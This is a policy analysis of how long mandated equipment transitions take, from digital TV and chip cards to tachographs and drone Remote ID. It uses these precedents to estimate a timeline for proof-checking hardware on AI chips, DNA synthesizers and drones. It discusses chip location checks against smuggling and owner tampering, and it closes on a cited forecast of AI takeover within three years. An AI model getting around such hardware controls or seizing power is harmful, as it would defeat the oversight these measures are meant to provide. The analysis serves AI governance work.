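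A working product shows that a standard can be met, but not how soon the whole industry can meet it. In 1976, a Volvo met the strictest American emissions limits, but it had a small engine, expensive fuel injection and a sensor that needed replacing every 15,000 miles. General Motors might still have been unable to meet those limits on every large car within a year.

Suppliers also have their own interests. The catalyst maker Engelhard, which hoped to sell converters, said publicly that the 1975 limits were achievable. It later accused Chrysler of dropping it as a supplier in retaliation, but Chrysler said the decision was about cost. If the accusation was true, other suppliers may have kept quiet, and regulators would have heard too little about what was possible.

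### How often deadlines are missed

The best-known count, a 1985 study by the Environmental Law Institute and the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, found that the EPA had met only about 14% of the deadlines in environmental laws. The law firm Davis Polk tracked the rules that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required from financial regulators. By July 2013, the regulators had missed 62% of the 279 deadlines that had passed.

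These counts cover agencies that had to write rules, not owners who had to replace equipment, so they can't provide a failure rate for mandated transitions. They also treat a rule that was a week late the same as one that was ten years late. They are still relevant because a late standard gives owners less time to comply, as happened with REAL ID.

The cases in this section can't show how often regulators extend deadlines. Delayed transitions produce hearings, lawsuits and audits, while a deadline that passes without trouble leaves much less to study. Well-known delays are therefore overrepresented, and counting them would make extensions look more common than they are. A fair estimate would need a list of mandates compiled when governments issued them, before anyone knew which would be late.

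## The cases compared by duration, holdouts and enforcement tools

The cases described so far can suggest which tools moved owners and roughly how long they took, but only if the years are comparable. The table therefore follows three rules:

- The clock starts when an authority first announces a requirement with a date.
- The first deadline is the earliest date the authority ever set for equipment already in use. The final deadline is the last date for any group of owners the requirement covered, apart from special waivers.
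- The 90% year is when 90% of the covered units, users or transactions complied, by the best measure available.

The table excludes rules that cover only new products, such as those on car emissions and safety features, because they give owners of older machines no deadline. The year 2000 repairs have no single order date, so their duration is measured from the first government-wide progress report. The IPv6 row covers only the 2020 order, the first to require agencies to remove IPv4.

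| Transition | Announced | First deadline | Final deadline | Share at first deadline | 90% reached | Main lever | Main holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US analog television | 1997 | 2006 | 2009 | No figure | 2008 (homes with a working set) | Hard cutoff and subsidy | Younger, African American and Hispanic households |
| Federal year 2000 repairs | 1997 | March 1999 | January 2000 | 92% of critical systems | 1999 | A date nobody could move | Medicare contractors |
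| REAL ID | 2005 | 2008 | 2025 | No figure | No figure | Hard cutoff, later a fee | State legislatures |
| Positive train control | 2008 | 2015 | 2020 | No figure | By 2020 | Hard cutoff | Railroads still testing or connecting systems |
| California diesel trucks | 2008 | 2011 | 2023 | No figure | Not by 2022 (over 85%) | Hard cutoff through registration | Small fleets, out-of-state trucks |
| ADS-B Out | 2010 | 2020 | 2020 | About half of all aircraft, including many that did not need it | No figure | Hard cutoff | Airlines with older GPS receivers |
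| US chip cards | 2011 | 2015 | 2021 | 2% of in-person transactions | 2023 or 2024 | Liability shift | Small shops, fuel pumps |
| British smart meters | 2011 | 2019 | 2030 | 37% of meters | Not reached (72%) | Duty on suppliers, with penalties | Reluctant households, tenants |
| AT&T 3G closure | 2019 | 2022 | 2022 | About two-thirds of alarm radios, including Verizon's | No figure | Hard cutoff | Alarm customers, older cars |
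| Federal IPv6-only order | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | 28 of over 200,000 assets at the IRS | Not reached | Procurement rule, no penalties | Agencies with older systems |
| Federal post-quantum migration | 2022 | 2030 | 2035 | Not yet due | Not reached | Procurement rule | Equipment nobody can update |

Only four of the transitions have a recorded year in which they reached 90% completion. Television took 11 years, train control at most 12, chip cards 12 or 13, and the year 2000 repairs two. The British smart meter rollout has already taken 15 years without reaching that level. Television took only two years if counted from the 2006 law that set a firm date, and many homes with televisions had cable or satellite and never had to do anything.

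Of the dates that had arrived by 2026, the ADS-B date, AT&T's closure date and January 1, 2000 held. OMB also kept its IPv6 dates but did not enforce them.

Small organizations are often among the holdouts. In December 1999, OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999) showed that the 24 largest agencies had finished work on 99.9% of their critical systems, but only 40 of 49 small agencies had finished all of theirs, and small businesses and local governments still had work to do. Most of the California trucks that still needed replacing in 2022 belonged to fleets of ten or fewer, according to CARB (2022). Small owners have fewer machines over which to spread the cost of learning a rule and arranging the work.

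### When each lever works

A liability shift works when losses are frequent and traceable, as they are with card fraud. In the two years after the US liability shift, chip use rose from 2% to 41% of in-person transactions. The incentive was weak, however, for businesses that expected small losses, such as restaurants.

The liability shift moved fraud losses more reliably than it reduced them. A later Kansas City Fed briefing by Fumiko Hayashi, who also worked on the chargeback study, reports that in-person fraud on debit payments over networks such as Visa and Mastercard cost merchants 7.9 cents per $100 of sales in 2021 and banks 4.3 cents. Cardholders lost another 2.5 cents, up sharply from 2019, although neither regulators nor the networks had reduced cardholders' protection.

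Subsidies suit owners who are poor or who gain nothing from upgrading, but upgrading still takes effort. Up to 35% of American households could be affected by the end of analog television, yet only 13% had requested coupons by the end of August 2008, according to GAO's *Ensuring an Effective Transition to Digital TV*. Requests surged only as the deadline approached. British suppliers recover the cost of smart meters through everyone's bills, so a household saves nothing by refusing one. Even so, more than a quarter of meters are still not smart.

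A hard cutoff requires someone who controls a shared system, such as an airspace, a phone network or a vehicle register, and is willing to shut people out of it. The FAA could exclude individual aircraft and California could exclude individual trucks, but stopping the trains or turning away millions of airline passengers would have hurt the public. The authorities backed down in those cases, as the hold-up model predicts.

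Keeping to a cutoff date does not ensure that every owner is ready. AT&T began closing its 3G network while about a third of the alarm industry's radios still needed replacing, and about 2.5 million homes were completely unready two days after the television shutoff.

A procurement rule works only if the buyer is large enough to influence manufacturers and checks what it buys. The federal government is large enough, but the IRS audit found that purchases were poorly checked. Agencies did better at buying products ready for the year 2000, but they would have needed working computers even without a rule. The NSA's post-quantum purchasing rule, which starts in January 2027, may be a better test of whether such rules work.

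British smart meters fit none of these four levers, because suppliers had a duty to install them and paid small penalties for missing their targets. California's fines were also small. CCJ's *California says it banned 230,000 trucks. What's next?* reports a $1,000 penalty for a noncompliant truck cited on the road, far less than the cost of a newer truck. A fine much smaller than the cost of complying gives an owner little reason to hurry.

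Little research compares these tools across industries. Trencher and colleagues reviewed studies of phase-outs, from toxic substances such as lead and mercury to fossil fuels, and found that much of the knowledge remains confined to particular disciplines. Gerard and Lave's comparison of car emission rules with airbags comes closer, but covers only two cases in one industry.

### Where the measurements disagree

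California's diesel figures depend heavily on which vehicles are counted. CARB reported in 2022 that more than 85% of all affected vehicles, about 1.58 million, already had the 2010 or newer engines that the rule would require in 2023. The Diesel Technology Forum (2023), an industry group, found that 48% of California's commercial diesel vehicles in December 2021 were from 2011 or later. Much of the gap probably arises because CARB includes out-of-state trucks that enter California, while the forum includes some vehicles too light for the rule and counts 2010 models as old.

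Another private count suggests that CARB overestimated the number of old trucks. CARB estimated that 36,900 California trucks and up to 192,400 from other states still had engines from 2007 to 2009. CCJ cites a data firm that found only 75,951 trucks of roughly those years with any recorded activity in California over five years, about a third of CARB's total. CARB usually assumes that an engine is a year older than its truck. Even an accurate count would not show which trucks have failing filters, a problem researchers found at Oakland.

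For counterfeit cards, the disagreement is about whether the problem got better at all. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American merchants fell by 62% between 2015 and early 2019. The Kansas City Fed briefing calculates the rate for debit cards from Federal Reserve data:

| Counterfeit fraud, cents per $100 of in-person debit payments | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks such as Visa and Mastercard | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
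| Smaller networks that traditionally use PINs | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

Both sources could be right, because Visa's figures stop in 2019 and include credit cards. But the debit figures suggest that the improvement did not last on the larger networks. One possible reason is that criminals make counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips, so a chip terminal may read the stripe instead. The briefing's rates come from larger banks and rely on an assumption about how those banks' payments divide between shops and the internet, so they are not conclusive either.

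A completion rate can also rise because unfinished systems are removed from the list. The share of critical federal systems that were ready for the year 2000 rose from 27% in November 1997 to 35% early the next year. Meanwhile, managers at several agencies had dropped systems from their critical lists, according to Route Fifty's *OMB pushes year 2000 cost estimate up by $785 million* (1998). If 27 of an agency's 100 critical systems are ready and it reclassifies 23 of the others as not critical, its share rises to 35% without any repairs. It is unclear how much of the actual increase came from reclassification.

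Before the television shutoff, Nielsen and the broadcasters' association disagreed about how many homes were unready. Nielsen put the number at 5.8 million in February 2009, according to Advanced Television's *2.8m US homes not ready for switchover* (2009). TV Technology's *Nielsen says 5.8 million households still unprepared for DTV transition; NAB disagrees* reports that the association argued some of those homes were unready only in the strictest technical sense.

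Coupon redemption was a misleading measure of how prepared older viewers were for the US switch to digital television. GAO found that elderly households were less likely to redeem the converter-box coupons they received, but Nielsen found them the most prepared. In Britain, a Citizens Advice survey cast doubt on the official count of working smart meters. Citizens Advice also says that 1.2 million households have not received the accurate bills they expected since getting a smart meter.

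Some independent counts agree closely. For 2022, EMVCo put the chip's share of American in-person transactions at 87.2%, and the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Detailed Data, NPIPS (CY 2021 and 2022)* put it at 87.5%. Payment systems record every transaction, so neither count depends on merchants' assessments of their own progress. IPv6 measurements are also automatic, but they count different things. The Internet Society's average of four of them, 43%, is a convenient summary but not a share of any single quantity.

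### Forecasts of adoption and of harm

Even people with good data expected chip terminals to spread much faster than they did. Payments Security Task Force's *Nearly Half of U.S. Merchant Terminals to Accept Chip in 2015* (2014) collected forecasts from processors that handled about 80% of American purchase volume. Aite Group (2015) interviewed merchants and processors and was even more optimistic. The lowest of the three forecasts, from the research firm Javelin, was also too high. Javelin expected barely a quarter of merchants to be ready in October 2015, according to American Banker's *Barely 25% of Merchants Will Be EMV Compliant in October*.

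| Forecast | Predicted | Recorded or later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US terminals that accept chips, end of 2015 | 47% or more (task force), 59% (Aite Group) | About 8.5% of storefronts in September 2015 |
| British meters that are smart, end of 2020 | 70–75% | 42% |
| Year when 95% of American cars have stability control | 2029 | 2034 |
| California trucks out of compliance in 2023 | 200,000 | 36,900 (2022 estimate) |
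| Built-in chips that would fail in 2000 | 2–3% | 0.001% |

Only 55% of storefronts accepted chips two years after the deadline, according to Digital Transactions' *Some 2.5 Million, Or 55%, of All Merchant Locations Now Accept EMV*. Storefronts and terminals are different units, since a large store has many terminals, but the forecasts were still far too optimistic. The processors may have known how many terminals shops planned to install but underestimated the queue for certification.

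*U.S. Move to Chip Cards on Track* (Payments Security Task Force, 2015) reported that eight banks expected 98% of their cards to have chips by the end of 2017. The national figure at that point was 58.5%. The eight banks may still have met their forecast, because they handled only about half of the country's card payments and smaller banks could have lagged.

Forecasts of problems tended to be too pessimistic. Far fewer built-in chips were faulty than experts had predicted, and the sulfuric acid hazard that delayed American car emission limits never appeared. The estimate of 200,000 trucks was partly a warning, which owners had more than three years to act on. A regulator that believes both kinds of forecast may therefore set a deadline too early and then postpone it to avoid harm that would not have occurred.

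### How far the comparison can be trusted

Eleven transitions are too few to rank the enforcement tools, and several are well known because they went badly. Authorities also combined tools. The television transition used a cutoff, a subsidy and a rule on new sets, while California used fines, grants and registration. Nobody ran the same transition without its mandate, so the table cannot show how many owners would have upgraded anyway. That number can be large, as it was for collision warning once carmakers began fitting it voluntarily.

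Several findings also depend on a single source each. One study supplies the fraud losses for each type of merchant, and one audit of one agency supplies most of the detail on the IPv6-only order. The alarm figures come from an industry that wanted more time. One research team found the failing diesel filters, although CARB's own smoke tests also found more faulty trucks than its records suggested.

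The best-supported conclusion is that reported completion overstates how much equipment works as intended. Auditors, scientists and a consumer charity, using different methods, found this in trucks, meters and federal computers. There is also fairly good evidence that a cutoff holds better when an authority can apply it to one owner at a time. Aircraft and trucks fit this pattern, as do the cases where authorities backed down on cutoffs for trains, airports and carmakers.

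The evidence that replacement usually takes more than a decade is weaker, because the measured duration depends partly on the chosen start date and researchers study slow transitions more. However, the chip card, train control and smart meter cases show that a transition can take that long even when the replacement technology already exists.

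## How long proof-checking hardware might take to phase in

Nobody has yet had to install proof-checking hardware, so any estimate of how long it would take has to rely on experience with other devices. The closest precedents are components added to computers, trucks and drones to check or report what the machine is doing.

### The security chip in Windows computers

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip that stores cryptographic keys and helps a computer confirm that nobody has altered its startup software. Microsoft has required the current version, TPM 2.0, in new models of Windows computers since 2016. In 2021, it announced that Windows 11 would need the chip and that support for Windows 10 would end in October 2025. Computers still running Windows 10 after that would work but would no longer receive free security fixes by default.

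The company StatCounter uses visits to a sample of websites to estimate how many computers run each version of Windows. The figures below come from heise online's *Windows 10*, Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind* (2025), TechPlugged's *Windows 10 refuses to fade as Windows 11 adoption continues to stall* and Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026).

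| Month | Share of Windows computers running Windows 10 |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 61.8% |
| October 2025 (support ends) | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | 42.7% |
| February 2026 | 26.3% |

Office computers last roughly three to five years, so most of those in use in October 2025 were probably new enough to have the chip. Many owners hadn't upgraded to Windows 11, which also doesn't support some older processors, even in computers that have the chip. The table is therefore a better guide to how owners respond to a deadline than to how many computers lack the chip.

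Microsoft also softened the deadline by offering some users free Windows 10 security updates into 2026, and many businesses have kept Windows 10 under extended support. The February figure may exaggerate recent progress because it includes a fall of 9.5 percentage points in one month, which seems too fast to be all upgrades. TweakTown's *Windows 11 market share slips, users retreat back to Windows 10* notes that only Microsoft knows the true numbers.

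### Tamper-resistant recorders in European trucks

A tachograph records how long a truck driver has driven and rested. Drivers and their employers sometimes want to falsify the record, so the device has to resist tampering by its own users, as a proof checker would. The European Union's second-generation smart tachograph is harder to tamper with than earlier models. It also records border crossings and sends data to roadside inspectors by radio, according to *Smart Tachograph 2*, a guide from the RHA, a British haulage association.

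A July 2020 regulation required owners to retrofit the device to trucks that operate outside the country where they are registered. Ireland's Road Safety Authority lists the dates.

| Vehicles | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New heavy vehicles | August 21, 2023 |
| Trucks with analog or older digital tachographs | December 31, 2024 |
| Trucks with a first-generation smart tachograph | August 18, 2025 |
| Vans over 2.5 tonnes carrying goods abroad for hire | July 1, 2026 |

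The European Commission's *Retrofit of smart tachograph v2 in vehicles operating in a Member State*, a March 2024 note, estimated that several hundred thousand vehicles would need the device by each of the two truck deadlines. Workshops already had to inspect every tachograph at least every two years. The Commission calculated that close to 80% of the vehicles could get the new device during an inspection they needed anyway.

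In a survey by the road transport industry's international body, IRU (2024), companies had not scheduled a retrofit for 27.7% of the tachographs due for calibration. Between August 2023 and February 2024, a third of retrofit requests failed, partly because of shortages of devices, spare parts and workshop appointments. At one point before the first deadline, the manufacturer Continental estimated that only about 7% of the trucks subject to that deadline had the new device.

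European officials then postponed enforcement of that deadline by two months, to February 28, 2025, according to TachoSafe's *Retrofit Deadline Extended*. By June, IRU (2025) found the new device in 72.1% of the French tachographs it surveyed and 70.4% of the Polish ones. The French share was rising by about 8.6 percentage points a month. At that rate, 10.7% of French tachographs would still have lacked the device at the August deadline.

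IRU's *EU trucking companies meet smart tachograph deadline after delays* announced that companies had met the final deadline, although shortages and technical problems had nearly prevented it. The IRU represents those companies, and its own projection two months earlier makes full compliance doubtful. Still, the industry converted most of a very large fleet within two years of the device's introduction and about five years after the law. Workshops already knew how to do the job, and an inspector in Germany could fine the owner of an outdated truck €1,500. Trucks could also do the same work with the new device as before.

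### Remote ID for drones

The United States had much less success with drones. In January 2021, the FAA issued a rule, known as Remote ID, that requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location by radio. An owner can buy a drone with a built-in transmitter, attach a broadcast module to an old drone, or fly only in approved areas.

The FAA's 2019 proposal would also have required drones to report their position over the internet. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) explains that the agency dropped this requirement after discovering unexpected difficulties. Leaving out this hardest part of the proposal helped the FAA get to a final rule in just over a year.

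Drone owners had until September 16, 2023 to comply with the FAA's remote identification requirement. That week, the FAA promised leniency for violations until March 16, 2024, because modules were scarce and too expensive and it had been late in approving flying areas (*Enforcement Policy Regarding Operator Compliance Deadline for Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, 2023). After that, owners risked fines or the loss of their pilot certificates (FAA, 2024).

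A year later, most registrations still had no Remote ID, according to the FAA's counts for April 2025. The counts appear in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) by ASSURE, a university research group that works for the agency.

| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID | Share of those using an add-on module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 50.0% | 18.7% |
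| Recreational | 456,169 | 30.5% | 23.8% |

These figures imply that about 596,000 registrations had no built-in transmitter on record, and that owners had added a module for only about 72,000, or 12%. Some of the others fly only in approved areas, and ASSURE thinks the registry lags behind the equipment in use. Even so, retrofitting was much rarer than buying a new drone that already complied.

A drone lawyer's December 2025 count gives an even lower retrofit rate. Rupprecht Law examined 7,459 registered aircraft from four manufacturers, and 62% appeared not to comply. Of the 4,630 without a recognized built-in transmitter, 18 listed a module. These rates do not apply to all drones, because the lawyer chose the manufacturers from the firm's own practice and many owners may have registered the wrong serial number. Rupprecht suggests that the FAA refuse to approve a model for certain commercial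 uses until it has Remote ID built in, which would move the burden from thousands of owners to a few manufacturers.

Drone owners also had little reason to fear getting caught. The state, local and tribal police GAO interviewed for its 2024 report knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA did not show GAO until April 2026 that it had briefed police on an application that displays the registration of a drone flying nearby.

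### The growing stock of AI chips

AI chips differ from trucks and drones in how fast their number is growing. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power in place tripled in 2025.

The number of chips grows more slowly than their total computing power, because each new generation is faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about advanced AI, projected that the quantity of chips would grow 1.65-fold a year and their efficiency 1.35-fold. The table applies the growing-stock formula to a rule that covers only new chips, assuming that no old chips are retired.

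| Yearly growth | What is growing | Old share after 3 years | Old share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65× | Number of chips (forecast) | 22% | 8% |
| 2× | Number of chips (assumed) | 12.5% | 3% |
| 2.5× | Computing power (recent sales) | 6% | 1% |
| 3× | Computing power (2025) | 4% | 0.4% |

If the number of chips doubles every year, chips made before the rule will make up at most 12.5% of the total after three years, but all of them may still be running. Nvidia, the largest maker, said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million newer Blackwell GPUs, not counting sales to China. A rule on new chips that began that month would not have covered those 7 million GPUs, which are probably far more than anyone has used to train a single model.

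Old chips will eventually go out of use. In its sales methodology, Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, but its *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact figure is controversial and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Data centers often replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity and space. But if new chips would not run some programs, an old chip that runs anything might be worth keeping, or selling to someone who wanted it for that reason.

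### A dated timeline

Suppose a country passes a law requiring proof-checking hardware on January 1, 2027. That is implausibly early, and each year of delay would move every date below by a year. The low case assumes that things go well:

- Regulators finish a standard for AI chips and drones in two years by limiting it to a simple rule, and one for synthesizers and industrial controllers in three.
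- Chipmakers meet the standard within a year by adding a part to existing designs. Other manufacturers take two years.
- The number of AI chips doubles every year and each chip lasts three years. Drones last two.
- The law makes owners retrofit synthesizers and controllers. As with French tachographs, about 90% comply in two years, and authorities shut down the rest a year later.

The high case assumes that setting the standard takes eight years, as it did for NIST's first post-quantum standards. Manufacturers then take four years to build it into every new unit, twice the gap between the Hopper and Blackwell chip generations. The case also assumes that owners replace old units only when they wear out and that the number of units in use does not grow. AI chips last six years, drones five, and synthesizers and controllers 15.

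The lifespans for chips and controllers come from Epoch AI and NIST. The synthesizer figure is based on the one for controllers because both are expensive machines that do one job for years. The drone figures are guesses informed by ASSURE's radio sensors, which stopped detecting most drones after about a month, though some owners had probably just moved out of range.

| Milestone (low case to high case) | AI chips | Drones | Synthesizers and industrial controllers |
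|---|---|---|---|
| Standard complete | End of 2028 to end of 2034 | End of 2028 to end of 2034 | End of 2029 to end of 2034 |
| Every new unit complies | End of 2029 to end of 2038 | End of 2030 to end of 2038 | End of 2031 to end of 2038 |
| 90% of units comply | Early 2032 to mid-2044 | Late 2032 to mid-2043 | End of 2033 to mid-2052 |
| No old units left in use | End of 2032 to end of 2044 | End of 2032 to end of 2043 | End of 2034 to end of 2053 |

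In the high case for synthesizers, for example, every new machine complies from the start of 2039. If each machine lasts exactly 15 years, 90% of the machines in use comply by mid-2052, 13.5 years later, and the last old machine retires at the end of 2053.

The transition could take longer than in the high case. If synthesizers failed at random instead, with the same mean life, the 90% date would move from 2052 to 2073. Neither case includes the extensions that regulators often grant. On the other hand, the phases can overlap, since a manufacturer can start designing a product while regulators are still arguing about the details.

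The last row also assumes that nobody hides a machine or keeps one in storage. An old drone kept in a cupboard can still fly, even though it may be useless to its owner.

### The case for a fast transition

The case for a fast phase-in is strongest for AI chips, because only a few companies would have to change their designs. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A change by a single supplier can also reach many machines at once. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

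The chips are also concentrated in large data centers, which inspectors can find. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, so US law could cover most of it. A chip regulator could begin with a few dozen companies, whereas the FAA had to reach hundreds of thousands of drone owners.

Much of the necessary technology may already exist. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, argues that leading AI chips already contain many of the features needed to enforce rules on the chip. Because FlexHEG uses a separate processor, chipmakers might not have to redesign their main product, and a retrofit version could convert chips already in data centers.

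### The case for a slow transition

Someone who accepts all of that could still expect a slow transition, because the difficult part is making hardware that resists tampering by its owner. A truck company gains a little by falsifying a tachograph. A government or criminal group that wanted to train a forbidden AI model could spend far more on breaking into a chip, and would need to defeat only one design. A standard that regulators rushed out in two years might not withstand such an attack.

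There is also no agreed safety rule for the hardware to enforce. The FAA could drop the harder part of Remote ID and still have a useful product, but if the authorities dropped the harder part of a biology rule, the synthesizer might still print a dangerous virus. Owners would also have a reason to wait for a second standard if they doubted that the first would last.

One country's law also has limits. About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself, and an American rule could not easily reach those chips. Supporters of a fast transition can reply that China is still far behind the United States in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a big Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. But before China caught up, the world would need something like the global standard that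 Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

The slow view is more convincing for synthesizers and industrial controllers. These machines can last 10 to 15 years, many organizations own them, and their numbers are not doubling every year. Retrofitting could remove much of the delay, as it did for trucks, but few drone owners retrofitted when enforcement was weak. Laboratories are easier to inspect than drone owners, so the result would depend largely on whether anyone inspected them. The fast view is more plausible for AI chips in large data centers, provided the rule also covers chips already installed.

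### The Chip Security Act as an early test

The Chip Security Act, a bill on exported AI chips, is an early test of how quickly a hardware rule can be put in place, because it would require only a way to detect illegal diversion, which is much less than proof checking. The Commerce Department could choose methods such as inspections, company statements or electronic location checks.

In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy. Otherwise, a smuggler could use another computer near the server to reply in the chip's place.

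The industry has publicly questioned whether this is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately replied, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the account from MIT Technology Review.

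The account may not be accurate, because Foster wants the bill to pass and the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions. If it is, the company acted much like the carmakers that told California in 1964 that they needed more time and then met the deadline without it. Regulators setting a standard for proof checkers would face the same difficulty, because the companies that know most about what is feasible would also have to pay to meet the standard.

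The committee's version of the bill also allows "periodic" inspections to check compliance, but Rehman objects that an owner who knows the schedule could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. Inspectors of proof-checking hardware would need to arrive unannounced for the same reason.

Lawmakers introduced the chip location bill in May 2025. In November 2026, it was one of three chip security bills that negotiators were considering for the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year, so the location rule could take about two and a half years to go from introduction to enforcement, even though it may need no new hardware. By comparison, two years for a proof-checking standard looks optimistic.

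### What AI progress changes

In their 2023 proposal, Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the program and proving it correct "the two really hard steps." Their example was seL4, a small operating system core that people had proved correct with enormous effort. AI has since written a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. A proof about a drone's software is a different kind of problem, but finding proofs no longer looks like the step that will determine how long the phase-in takes.

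The specification is now a bigger obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of it, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. AI could draft a rule for synthesizers in an afternoon and search for sequences it fails to catch. But governments, laboratories and manufacturers would still have to agree on which research to allow and who may change the rule later. Tegmark and Omohundro propose governing such changes with a second layer of formal rules, such as a voting procedure.

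Certification would also be slow. A proof that a program obeys its specification relies on a description of the hardware, so testers have to check whether the real chip still matches that description when an attacker heats it, drills into it or interferes with its power supply. AI should make this testing faster, but it should also help attackers, so certifiers might have to keep repeating the tests.

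AI progress would do least to speed up the replacement of machines already in place. Suppose AI cut the first two phases of the high case from 12 years to three. The transition for AI chips would then finish at the end of 2035 instead of 2044, taking nine years instead of 18. The one for synthesizers would finish at the end of 2044 instead of 2053, but it would still take 18 years, down from 27, because the machines would last 15 years however quickly the standard was ready. Some laboratories might replace their old machines early to get better ones, but those that wanted to avoid the checker probably wouldn't.

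### Whether the hardware would arrive in time

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Even in the low case, when those three years end in November 2029, chipmakers would still be converting their production lines, no synthesizer maker would have had a finished standard to build to, and nearly all the AI chips in use would be unprotected.

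If Christiano is right, proof-checking hardware cannot be the main defense. Governments would have to rely on measures that work with existing machines, such as inspecting large data centers or limiting what companies may train in them. It might be possible to retrofit a few machines at the most dangerous sites in the time available, but not to convert all existing machines.

Other forecasters expect much more time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong prediction records. By 2047, the phase-in would be complete for AI chips and drones even in the high case, but for synthesizers and controllers only in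 the low case.

The two forecasts are about different events, and an AI system could help someone make a virus long before it could outperform nearly every lawyer and accountant. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's results in mathematics, and some members might now give earlier dates. A government that took both forecasts seriously would want the low case. For synthesizers, the low and high dates are 19 years apart, and 12 of those years depend on whether the law covers machines already in use.
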